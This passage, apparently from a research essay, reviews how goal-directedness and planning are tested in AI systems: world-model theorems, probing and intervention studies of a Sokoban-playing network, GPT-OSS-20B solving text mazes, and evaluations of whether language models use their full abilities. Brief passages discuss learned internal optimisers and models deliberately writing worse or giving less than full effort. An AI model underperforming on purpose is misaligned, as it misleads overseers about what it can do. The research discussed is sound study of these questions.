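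Suppose a door opens on 75% of pushes and the system has a failure rate of 0.1. If the system can handle goals of depth 101, the estimate will be within 0.065 of the true probability. At depth 1,001, it will be within 0.02.

The proof works by offering the system bets. For example, the system's first action might choose whether it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in the next 100 pushes or if it opens more than k times. A system that bets well should choose "more than k" for every k up to 74 and "at most k" from 75 onwards. The switching point shows what the system has learned about the door, without anyone having to look inside the system.

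Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and that the system can see the full current state and get from any state to any other. The toy world fails the last condition, since the guard can't leave the room or bring the target back to life. The theorem would apply only to a version in which the guard could start the round again.

They also tested the method on systems that break the main assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every system they trained failed completely at some goals. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell as the systems learned to handle deeper goals.

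Later papers weaken the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to systems that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The second extension shows how little the bets require of a system. Only the first action requires any knowledge. After that, the system can do as well as possible by moving at random, because with unlimited time it will push the door often enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of competence at every goal with good average performance.

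In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the original requirement was too strong. They prove that an imperfect policy that depends only on the current state and the goal will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 once the goal is deep enough. They therefore test a system's knowledge one transition at a time, which suits cases where success depends on a single step, such as logging in to a website. Their procedure compares the system's knowledge with the true probability of each transition, so it works only in environments where those probabilities are already known.

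These theorems leave out several things that matter for ascribing a goal. Richens and colleagues prove that a system that only has to get the next step right needn't contain a model. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that a system must make distinctions its goals never test. If none of the guard's tasks depend on whether a punch can kill, its choices needn't contain that information.

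The goal is also an input to the system from the start, so the theorems can't show that a system has formed one. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the system uses it to plan. A big enough table, with entries for every goal and every history, would pass all the bets. An experimenter could recover the door's 75% from the table's entries as easily as from the choices of a planner that stored the number in its action model.

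## A Sokoban-playing network that learned to plan

Someone has to look inside a system to find out whether it plans with the model its choices reveal. Researchers have done this with a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

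Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained the network by reward alone. It gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for each move. Training adjusted the weights to make well-rewarded moves more likely. The researchers gave the network neither a planner nor a description of the rules. After a billion moves of training, it solved 99% of levels that were not used in training.

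The network has three layers, and each holds 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per square of the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move. It is recurrent, meaning its activity carries over from one move to the next.

### More time before the first move

Guez and colleagues considered how to describe a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and chose to judge planning by behavior rather than inner workings. They looked for three signs: coping with new layouts, learning from little data, and doing better with more computing time.

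To test the third sign, the researchers made the network do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board stayed the same, so the network got more runs through its layers but no new information. It solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. This looks like planning because extra computation can improve an unfinished plan but wouldn't change the answer from a fixed table of responses.

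But a network could use the time for something other than planning. For example, it could mark the squares where a box would get stuck, starting at every corner and spreading outwards one square at a time. With more time it would mark more of these squares and trap fewer boxes, without ever representing a sequence of moves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) raise the more general doubt that complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

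### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained their own network of the same design and then used probes, small models that each learn to read a given piece of information from a network's activity. For every square of the board, they tried to read two facts about the future:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it

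For a given square, each probe predicted up, down, left, right or never. Its only input was the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, so it had 32 × 5 = 160 weights, too few to solve a puzzle by itself. As a check, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the board instead of the network's activity, and these did far worse.

When the researchers drew the answers as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box and target. A few runs later, the plan was to push that box along a longer route.

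Bush and colleagues also built levels with a target at the mouth of a corridor and a box beside it. Pushing that box onto the target first earns a point but blocks the way to a second box at the far end. The network solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor had length 2, but needed three extra steps to do as well when it had length 14. The probes showed a route growing from the far end back to the mouth, after which the network changed its first push. The delay alone would not distinguish planning from a warning signal spreading from the far end, which would also take longer in a longer corridor.

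Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, noticed that the network often walks the player in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every move lowers the score. Forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. The plan decoded with probes also improved faster during circles than at comparable moments, so it seems fair to describe the circling as "stopping to think".

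### Changing the plan

A probe that predicts well shows that information is present in the network, but the network may not use it, just as the soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* did not use the shouted orders. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activity that carries it and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

Bush and colleagues intervened on the network's activity in 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long route, and in 200 more where one box could go to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to its activity on the short route, and the pattern for an arrow at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns from random,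 untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

| Layer changed | Player's path, trained probes | Player's path, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 56% for the first layer is less impressive than it would look without the control, since random patterns had the same effect in nearly a third of cases. The results for the third layer are much more convincing. The added arrow covered only the first square of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the plan decoded by the probes then followed the long route.

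Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, trying to change single moves on standard difficult levels. They also trained probes to predict which box the player would move next and which target it would fill next. In the table, a perfect prediction score is 100.

| What the probe reads | Prediction score | Behaviour followed the change |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box's next push | 86.4 | 49.3% |
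| Direction of the player's move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The prediction scores are consistent with the network first picking a box and then working out where to push it, but changing its information about the next box hardly ever changed what the player did. The order of the boxes may simply follow from the planned routes. But a failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may hold the same information in several places and the researchers may have changed only one of them.

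Even attempts to change the box directions succeeded only about half the time, and they seemed to work only when the new push would not obviously trap the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when Taufeeque and colleagues counted being able to steer the box in any of the three other directions as a success. When they stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. One would expect a system with a goal to react to interference this way. But the researchers suggest that some of this resistance arose because they changed only one square at a time, so activity on other squares still contradicted the change.

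### How a route grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then examined the weights themselves in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 held parts of planned routes. In a "right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means a box there will go right.

Erasing what those 59 channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

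Changing these channels directly also worked better than changing the patterns found by probes for the player's moves, where the success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. For box moves, the rise from 82.5% to 86.3% was within the margin of error. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had also picked up activity that merely accompanies the plan.

The network builds a route in four overlapping stages.

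1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board place the first marks beside boxes and targets.
2. Other weights copy each mark to the next square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker connections let the route turn.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

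The researchers tested the last two stages by breaking them. When they made the negative numbers at a wall positive, the planned route ran straight through the wall. When they removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

The network usually takes the shorter of two routes, although nothing in this process measures their length. Suppose each route starts with one mark at each end and grows by one square from both ends in each round. A route of 7 squares is then complete after 3 rounds and a route of 13 after 6, so the shorter route suppresses the longer one while the longer one is still incomplete.

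Taufeeque and colleagues checked this by partly filling in two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When each had two squares left, the network chose the long one. When the long route had three squares left and the short one two, it chose the short one. Although training had penalised the network 0.1 points for every move, it learned to favour whichever route connects first.

The researchers present the network as an example of an agent that learned to pursue a goal by optimising internally, a possibility Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A year before this work, several of the same researchers had reported, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest value. The later work did find routes competing before the player moves. But a route can win because it connected early, so its strength doesn't reliably predict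 how many points it will bring. The network still counts as searching, though crudely, if the standard is comparing alternatives.

The account still has gaps. It doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes, and moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. In one level, the network keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target.

The same kinds of channels and connections appeared in four more networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained from different random starting points. Their 2024 study also covered a network that keeps no information from one move to the next. A probe could still read its future box pushes, with a prediction score of 84.5, but such a network cannot benefit from waiting, so the test with extra time would not detect its plan. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) found that recurrent Sokoban networks of a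 related design did best with two to four layers, while networks without recurrence benefited from more. This fits the idea that a recurrent network builds its plan over several moves.

### New routes to the same goal

The network has at least part of an action model, the second of the five candidate features. The weights that extend a route encode the fact that a box pushed right moves one square right, and the negative numbers encode the fact that a box can't enter a wall. But these weights don't change after training, so if boxes began to slide two squares at every push, the network would presumably still mark the next square.

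The network also replans when a level changes. In five levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall across the planned route after play had begun, and each time the network formed a new plan. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network used it in three of five levels. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop trying to improve them. The network has the third feature, choice by predicted outcome, in a limited form. It drops routes that would run into a wall but doesn't directly compare how efficient the remaining ones are.

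The evidence for a separate goal representation is more mixed. Eight channels mainly mark where the targets are, and if someone moves a target in the picture, the planned routes should end in the new place. A Pac-Man ghost has about as much of a goal representation as this. But no known part of the network represents the requirement that boxes be on targets. That requirement seems to be built into the weights that start routes at boxes and targets and join them up, so the goal is hard to separate from the method of reaching it.

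A good test of retargetability would be to give the network a new goal, such as leaving every box one square short of a target or walking the player to the top left corner. The network can make all the necessary moves, but these studies identify no place where a researcher could write in either goal. A researcher could retrain the network or steer the player one square at a time, but would then be supplying the route.

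The interventions of Bush and colleagues don't fill this gap, because the box ended up on a target whichever route it took. The attempt to change the next target came closer, but it rarely worked, and even a success would only have changed which target the player filled first. A more informative experiment would copy the activity that marks a target onto an empty floor square, without changing the picture, and test whether the player pushes a box there. This might be hard to do cleanly, because the picture feeds into every layer on every run and routes would keep forming from the real targets.

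Bush and colleagues also tested the network on levels with no player. It still formed routes from boxes to targets, although none of its moves could affect the board. They take this as evidence that it searches for ways to connect boxes and targets regardless of what else is happening in the level.

A devaluation test would probably give a similar result. The trained network doesn't receive its score as an input, so if someone changed the scoring to subtract 10 points for finishing a level instead of adding them, the network would keep working out new routes and finishing levels until someone retrained it.

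## A language model navigating a grid

A language model can be given a new goal in plain words, whereas nobody has found a way to give the Sokoban network one without retraining it. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, navigate small mazes. Each maze is a square grid drawn in text, with # for a wall, _ for open floor, A for the model's position and G for the goal. The prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, explains these symbols and sets the objective of getting from A to G in as few steps as possible. The model reasons briefly in writing and then outputs UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT.

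The researchers generated 300 grids, ten for each combination of five sizes (7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 squares a side) and six wall densities, from open floor to mazes with no loops. The model attempted each grid ten times. The researchers judged its moves against the best moves from every position, which they found using A*, the search algorithm in *F.E.A.R.*'s planner.

The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 67% in the full mazes. A much simpler system, such as the rule that steers a Pac-Man ghost, would also score 100% on open floor, because every step that brings A closer to G is optimal, and it would also do worse as walls were added. The open-floor results are therefore good evidence that the model heads for G, but not that it works out routes.

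The researchers also reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (swapped its rows and columns) or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes alters the length of the shortest route, and none significantly affected the model's performance. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. But if the original grids included goals in every direction from the start, this test could miss a bias. A model that was good at going right and bad at going left would do better on some reflected grids and worse on others, so its average would stay the same.

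Swapping the two letters that mark the start and the goal in the prompt is also a small test of retargetability. After the swap, the model heads for a different square.

### A key that opens nothing

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to G and the model had to fetch a key first. The model succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. A ghost's steering rule could not do this, because it would head for G and get stuck at the door.

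The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Fewer than 3% of its moves were non-optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key. In a third set of grids, two routes to G were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67% of runs, and it reached G slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71% against 76%).

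The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of wrong moves would have gone the same way with no key there. On open floor, about half of possible moves bring the model closer to any given square. In a maze with only one side passage, nearly every wrong turn might lead towards whatever was at the end of that passage.

Removing the door resembles a devaluation test, since the key was useful only for opening the door. The toy guard's planner passed a similar test when it stopped reloading because bullets no longer worked. The model mostly passed too. It left the key alone in 83% of runs, and its behavior in the other 17% might be called a habit.

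However, the rats in devaluation experiments had learned to press a lever for a particular food before that food became unpleasant. GPT-OSS-20B had never gained anything from a key in these grids, and its weights did not change between runs, so any habit must have come from its earlier training. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

The prompt offers a simpler explanation. It describes how to pick up keys and open doors, emphasizes that the model must get the key before it can open a door, and includes a sample grid with a key and a door. A model that gave these instructions too much weight would fetch the key even with no training on games. Removing the instructions, or replacing the key with an object that has no obvious use, would help distinguish the two explanations.

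The analogy also fails because the outcome is reaching G, not picking up the key. Removing the door changes what picking up the key achieves, but reaching G is worth as much as before, so the experiment is closer to the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues. To devalue the outcome itself, one could tell the model in the prompt that reaching G no longer matters and that it should stay where it is. This would be easier for the model than a devaluation test is for a rat, which has to combine two things it learned separately.

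### A map inside the model

The model might make a wrong move because it has a false belief about the maze, much as the guard kept shooting when its action model was out of date. To look for such beliefs, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the square at any pair of coordinates held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The probes used the model's activity at the end of the prompt, after it had processed the whole grid but before it began to reason.

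On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the model's activations, got 39% of squares right. A small neural network got 76% right on those grids and about 70% across all sizes. The researchers conclude that the model holds a rough map in a form that a linear probe can't read. This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban probes gave, because those had only 160 weights each. The neural network has nearly three million in its first layer, so it could be computing more of the map itself.

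The decoded map is blurred. The probe usually marks the correct square as the goal, but it marks several neighbouring squares too. Its best guess at the goal's location is less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. The probe is much worse at finding walls. The map would be enough for moving towards the goal, but not for planning a route through a maze.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves in the real grid were right on the map. They take this to mean that a substantial share of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

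That conclusion also depends on how often a move that was wrong on the map was right in the real grid, which they report in an appendix. Together, the percentages imply roughly these numbers per 1,000 moves.

| | 7-by-7 grids | 15-by-15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the decoded map, wrong in the real grid | 13 | 128 |
| Right in the real grid, wrong on the decoded map | 86 | 131 |

If the model acted on the decoded map, its moves should follow the map when the map and the grid disagree. On small grids, its moves follow the real grid far more often, so the model must have information that the probe misses. On the largest grids, its moves follow each about equally often. False beliefs may well explain some of the errors there, but the 58% probably overstates how many.

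Arghal and colleagues think part of the problem is that they reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the real grid did. But with more candidates, any move is also more likely to count as right.

### Decoding a plan and changing it

Another probe predicted up to ten future moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing. For the first five moves together, it was more accurate before the reasoning, getting all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

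These results suggest that the model's activity contains some information about several moves ahead, and that reasoning strengthens the information about the next move while weakening the information about later ones. Larger probes did not consistently do better, which is evidence against the probe solving the mazes itself. But random guessing is a low baseline for predicting a sequence of moves. Routes often run straight for several squares, so a probe that had learned only this pattern would beat chance without decoding a plan.

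The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by altering its activity. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in where the agent or the goal was, and in which no move was right for both. They then copied activity from one grid's run into the other's. Copying it at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, whether they replaced the activity for the whole grid, for just the squares that differed, or at the points where the probes had read it. Copying it at all layers always changed the move if they did so at the grid's text or just before the answer.

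In the Sokoban network, changing one layer sent the player along a different route more than 90% of the time. The language model seems to spread the relevant information over many layers, so the failure doesn't rule out that the map affects its choices. Success at all layers doesn't show much either, because replacing everything the model has computed from one grid with what it computed from another is close to giving it the other grid. These results therefore don't settle whether the model uses the map that the probes decode.

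### Unable or not trying

Behavioural tests can also separate lack of ability from lack of goal-directedness. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

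GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

They estimate a model's abilities by breaking a task into parts and testing each part separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%.

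1. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers record its errors.
2. They simulate the tower task thousands of times, adding errors like these to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that then look tallest.
3. The average height of the simulated towers is what the model should manage if it measures as well as it can.

Suppose two models each choose from five blocks, and two blocks picked at random come to 15 centimetres on average.

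| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected tower with full use of its abilities | 17.4 cm | 16.4 cm |
| Tower it builds | 16.6 cm | 16.4 cm |
| Goal-directedness | 0.67 | 1 |

The first model builds the taller tower but gets the lower score, because it could have done better. Likewise, if someone holds the door shut, a planner whose table lacks Window would score well by this standard, because it uses every ability it has.

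In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, the program replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia as a distraction.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified set of towers, yet did no better than the others when they also had to choose what to build. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not.

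The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. This suggests that the score reflects something about a model and not just one puzzle.

The method depends on models doing their best in the separate tests. If a model was careless there too, the tests would underestimate its ability and the method would overestimate its goal-directedness. The model must also understand how the parts of the task fit together. The researchers checked the logs and found that the models nearly always understood this, although in the tasks with two towers they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

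Arghal and colleagues could have used the same approach in their mazes. They could have asked the model separately where the walls were and which way to go on a short stretch of the route, then simulated how well it should do on a whole grid. That would have given them a second estimate of how many wrong moves came from lack of ability, without using a probe.

### Incentives for newer models

The eight models were old by late 2026, and their scores may not carry over to stronger ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examines effort in seven more recent models, using a different method. The researchers first offered each model pairs of outcomes to learn which it preferred. They then asked it to write a competition entry and promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas.

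No model wrote reliably better for outcomes it had preferred. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a summary by one of the researchers, reports that the models wrote no better when they could save 1,000 human lives than when nothing was at stake. Telling the models to try harder did improve their writing, so they had room to do better. They wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful, such as research into bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups.

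One reader objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The researcher replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. Another reader cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that models' reports of how motivated they were by different tasks matched the tasks they chose. The researcher pointed out that this study varied the task, while the competition kept the task the same and varied only its consequences.

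The strongest encouragement the researchers could devise made no difference on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. They infer that the models already perform as well as they can on those tests. Newer models may therefore use more of their ability than the ones Everitt and colleagues tested, but this result doesn't show whether they would still measure a block only once.

### Where a prompted goal is

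The prompt is the most obvious candidate for the part of the system that specifies the outcome in the mazes. The objective is written there, apart from the weights, and anyone can replace it without retraining the model. The same is true of the language agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, which store their memories and plans as text. One had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party because its initial description included that goal.

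A planner gets its goals only from its goal slot, but training can give a language model tendencies that the prompt doesn't mention. Such a tendency probably explains the worse writing for harmful outcomes. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly. That model might stop measuring blocks because it is balancing two goals rather than pursuing one half-heartedly.

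In 2025, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman proposed a way to describe this mixture. They rely on interpretationism, the kind of view that Dennett holds. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) had already used interpretationism to argue that language models have a limited form of agency, since they can make up new names for new things. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Goldstein and Lederman propose that a language model tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, which are the values its later training reinforces, and that goals in the prompt also shape what it does.

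On this account, the model in the maze has a standing desire to be helpful, and the prompt makes reaching G the way to help. This also fits the writing competition fairly well. The user asked for a good essay, so a model that wanted to help would write one whether or not pandas were at stake, and a model that wanted to avoid harm would hold back if winning would fund a weapon. But fetching a useless key isn't helpful, and the objective doesn't call for it, so the account would have to treat it as a mistake or add another desire.

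It is also unclear what has the desire. The same weights can serve many conversations at once, each with a different objective, so it would be odd to say that GPT-OSS-20B itself has the goal of reaching a particular square. *Do LLMs Have Beliefs* raises the same question about beliefs, which might belong to the base model, the model with a certain prompt, or the model with a whole conversation.

Goldstein and Lederman ascribe desires to individual instances of a model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we interact with virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. He credits them with "quasi-desires", a term that leaves open whether they have real desires. Beckmann and Butlin make a case for personas, the characters a model can adopt, because a persona's beliefs and desires are more coherent, at least within a conversation. In the mazes,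 any of these is a better candidate for having the goal than the weights alone, because neither the weights nor the prompt both specifies the goal and chooses the moves.

### Lookup tables of shallow circuits

One objection to all these ascriptions is that a language model may only be retrieving suitable responses. *LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, develops a version of this idea to explain why the AI systems of early 2026 mostly don't pursue their goals ruthlessly. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems this capable would do so.

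1. A model has a fixed number of layers, so each calculation that it makes in producing one token, or unit of text, has to be short.
2. It can store a huge number of these short calculations, or circuits, because they can share the same weights.
3. Another shallow process selects circuits by features of the problem that it can detect quickly.
4. The output of one circuit can serve as input to another, so together they can do difficult work without any of them searching for the best way to reach a goal.

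As evidence, the author observes that models often try one strategy after another but seldom use the details of a failure to form a new one. Arghal and colleagues saw something similar when they hid the parts of the maze that the model had not yet come near. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Its written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same two mistakes.

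The circuits are very different from the table in Block's argument, which stored complete conversations. A 15-by-15 grid with a solid outer wall has 169 inner squares. If each can be wall or floor, there are about 7 × 10⁵⁰ layouts, too many for any model to store a move for each. If the model instead stores reusable pieces of calculation, it works out its answers, and Block's reason for denying intelligence to his machine no longer clearly applies.

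Several readers accepted the description but disputed its implications. One pointed out that shallow circuits can behave like logic gates, which can be combined into any program. Parts that don't search could therefore perform a search together, just as the planner in *F.E.A.R.* consists of simple machine instructions. This also counts against the author's hope that developers could make a model safe by checking its circuits one by one, since the combination might do something that no single circuit does. Another reader thought people mostly rely on shallow rules of thumb too.

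The author admits that written reasoning is the biggest difficulty for the argument, because it lets a model carry out a much longer series of steps. The author replies that each token can pass on only about ten bits of information. Readers answered that a model can also draw on its internal activity at earlier tokens, so much more information gets through. The model in the mazes reasoned in writing before every move, so it could have compared two routes that way even if no single pass through its layers contained a search.

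*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) presents a simpler version of the lookup view that is easier to test, in which a model can do only tasks that are similar enough to ones in its training data. If so, how rare a task is should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. For example, a slight change to the rules of chess should give a model more trouble than it gives a person.

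The mazes would be a good place to try this. The prompt could state that UP moves the agent down and DOWN moves it up, or that # marks open floor and _ marks a wall. Neither change makes the shortest route harder to find, and a planner would need only a corrected action model or map. If the language model's accuracy fell much more than a person's, that would support the lookup view. If its accuracy stayed about the same, the model would have adapted to a change in what its actions do, as Kenton and colleagues require of an agent.

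## How the cases compare, and which tests track which features

We can't say whether the language model has an action model until someone tests it on mazes with reversed controls, so that entry is blank in the table below. The table has several such blanks, all in the rows for the two learned systems. The entries for game characters and toy guards follow from their designs. In the last two rows, M marks a measured result and D marks one that follows from the design.

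| System | Goal representation | Action model | Choice by predicted outcome | Replanning | Retargetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy guard, three modes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Toy guard, 512-entry table | no | no | no | no | no |
| *No One Lives Forever 2* character | no | no | no | no | no |
| *Halo 2* character | no | no | only where to shoot from | no | only firing positions |
| *Pac-Man* ghost | yes | one tile | one tile ahead | no | yes |
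| Sim | yes | gains only | one interaction ahead | no | partly |
| Toy guard, HTN planner | no | yes | partly | yes | no |
| Toy guard, direct planner | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Toy guard, plans once a round | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| *F.E.A.R.* soldier | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sokoban network | partly (M) | partly (M) | limited (M) | yes (M) | unknown |
| Language model in a maze | yes, in the prompt (D) | unknown | unknown | unknown | yes (M) |

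The direct planner uses the algorithm of Prévost and colleagues, which builds a plan without comparing alternatives. The guard that plans once a round is new. It runs the full toy planner only at the start of each round, then follows the plan whatever happens.

### Which features matter most

Removing the comparison of alternatives changes little. The direct planner still works out new steps for a new goal, and it stays where it is if no action in its model would kill the target. It can't choose the more efficient of two plans, but a guard that has only one plan for entering a room can still be trying to get in.

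The guard that plans once a round loses more. If someone gives it a new goal between rounds, it starts the next round with a suitable plan. But if the door then sticks, it pushes until the round ends, like the guard with three modes. Because it doesn't replan during the round, its goal determines which plan it starts but has no effect on what it does at the door.

To isolate the goal representation, we can compare the HTN planner's guard with a version in which a goal task for TargetDead replaces the task Attack. Both have the same action model. When the player puts on bulletproof armour and someone updates that model, the original guard still shoots, while the new version punches. The replacement also makes the guard retargetable, so it adds both features at once.

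The ghost has a goal but almost no action model. If a wiring fault swaps left and right, the ghost runs away from its target, and its program contains no record of what "left" does to correct. For a planner with the same goal, correcting the action model would be enough to fix the problem.

The goal representation and the action model therefore matter most, but only together. The program has to use its action model to find steps that lead to the outcome in its goal representation, and then take those steps because they lead there. *F.E.A.R.*'s soldiers and the direct planner's guard meet this standard, and a Sim meets it for one interaction at a time.

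Retargetability is the best evidence for this combination, although the ghost is retargetable and has very little of the combination. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar property, redirectability, which Flint proposed in 2020. They doubt that it can identify an agent's decisions, because intervening on almost any part of a system changes the likely outcome. For example, deleting Reload from the three-mode guard's program changes how the round ends. In a planner, by contrast, the other steps change to suit the new outcome.

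### Which features each test can detect

In the next table, "yes" means a test gives good evidence for a feature, and "weakly" means other explanations remain likely. A dash means the test doesn't distinguish systems with the feature from those without it. M marks evidence researchers obtained from a working program, and D marks what follows from how the test works.

| Test | Goal representation | Action model | Choice by predicted outcome | Replanning | Retargetability |
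|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction after a disturbance | – | – | – | weakly (D) | – |
| Predictive test | – | – | – | – | – |
| Adaptation test | weakly (D) | yes (D) | weakly (D) | – | – |
| Devaluation test | yes (D) | – | weakly (D) | – | – |
| Changing only the goal | yes (D) | weakly (D) | weakly (D) | – | yes (M) |
| Extra time before moving | – | – | weakly (M) | – | – |
| Probe | weakly (M) | weakly (M) | weakly (M) | weakly (M) | – |
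| Changing activity or weights | unknown | yes (M) | weakly (M) | weakly (M) | unknown |

The predictive test has no entries because systems with the same policy get the same score, whatever their parts. A high score still helps identify which outcome to investigate.

Even where the table has a "yes", a system can pass the test without having the feature. The guard with 512 entries has no action model, but it passes the adaptation test when Shoot stops working. A tester can expose this only by trying something the programmer left out, such as a grenade. Similarly, a virtual pet whose only rule is "if hungry, go to the bowl" passes the devaluation test, because it stops visiting the bowl once feeding has made food worthless to it, but no part of its program specifies an outcome. Adams and Dickinson's rats are more convincing, because they stopped working for one particular food after an illness,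 which no simple hunger rule would cover.

A system can also fail a test for a feature it has. A planner fails the adaptation test if nobody updates its action model. The Sokoban network that keeps no information between moves does no better with extra time, though a probe can read its future pushes. The rat in *F.E.A.R.* has the goal KillEnemy but no action that could achieve it, so it scores zero for killing the player on MacDermott and colleagues' predictive measure.

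The predictive test can also miss a goal that arrives as an instruction. Suppose a prompt tells a language model to go to the left or right exit, with equal probability, and the model always obeys. If the utility function can depend only on which exit the model reaches, it predicts the model's choices no better than guessing, and the score is 0. If it can also depend on the instruction, the score is log 2 (0.69 nats), the maximum for two options. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction among the variables.

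Tests that are weak alone can support each other. Bush and colleagues count a system as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for separate evidence of each. They also saved a copy of their Sokoban network every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. For each copy, they measured how well a probe could read its plans and how many more levels it solved when it had to wait five steps before moving. The two measurements rose together. Either result alone has other explanations, but if the network didn't use its plans, it would be odd for it to start benefiting from extra time just as those plans became readable.

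### Other lists of features

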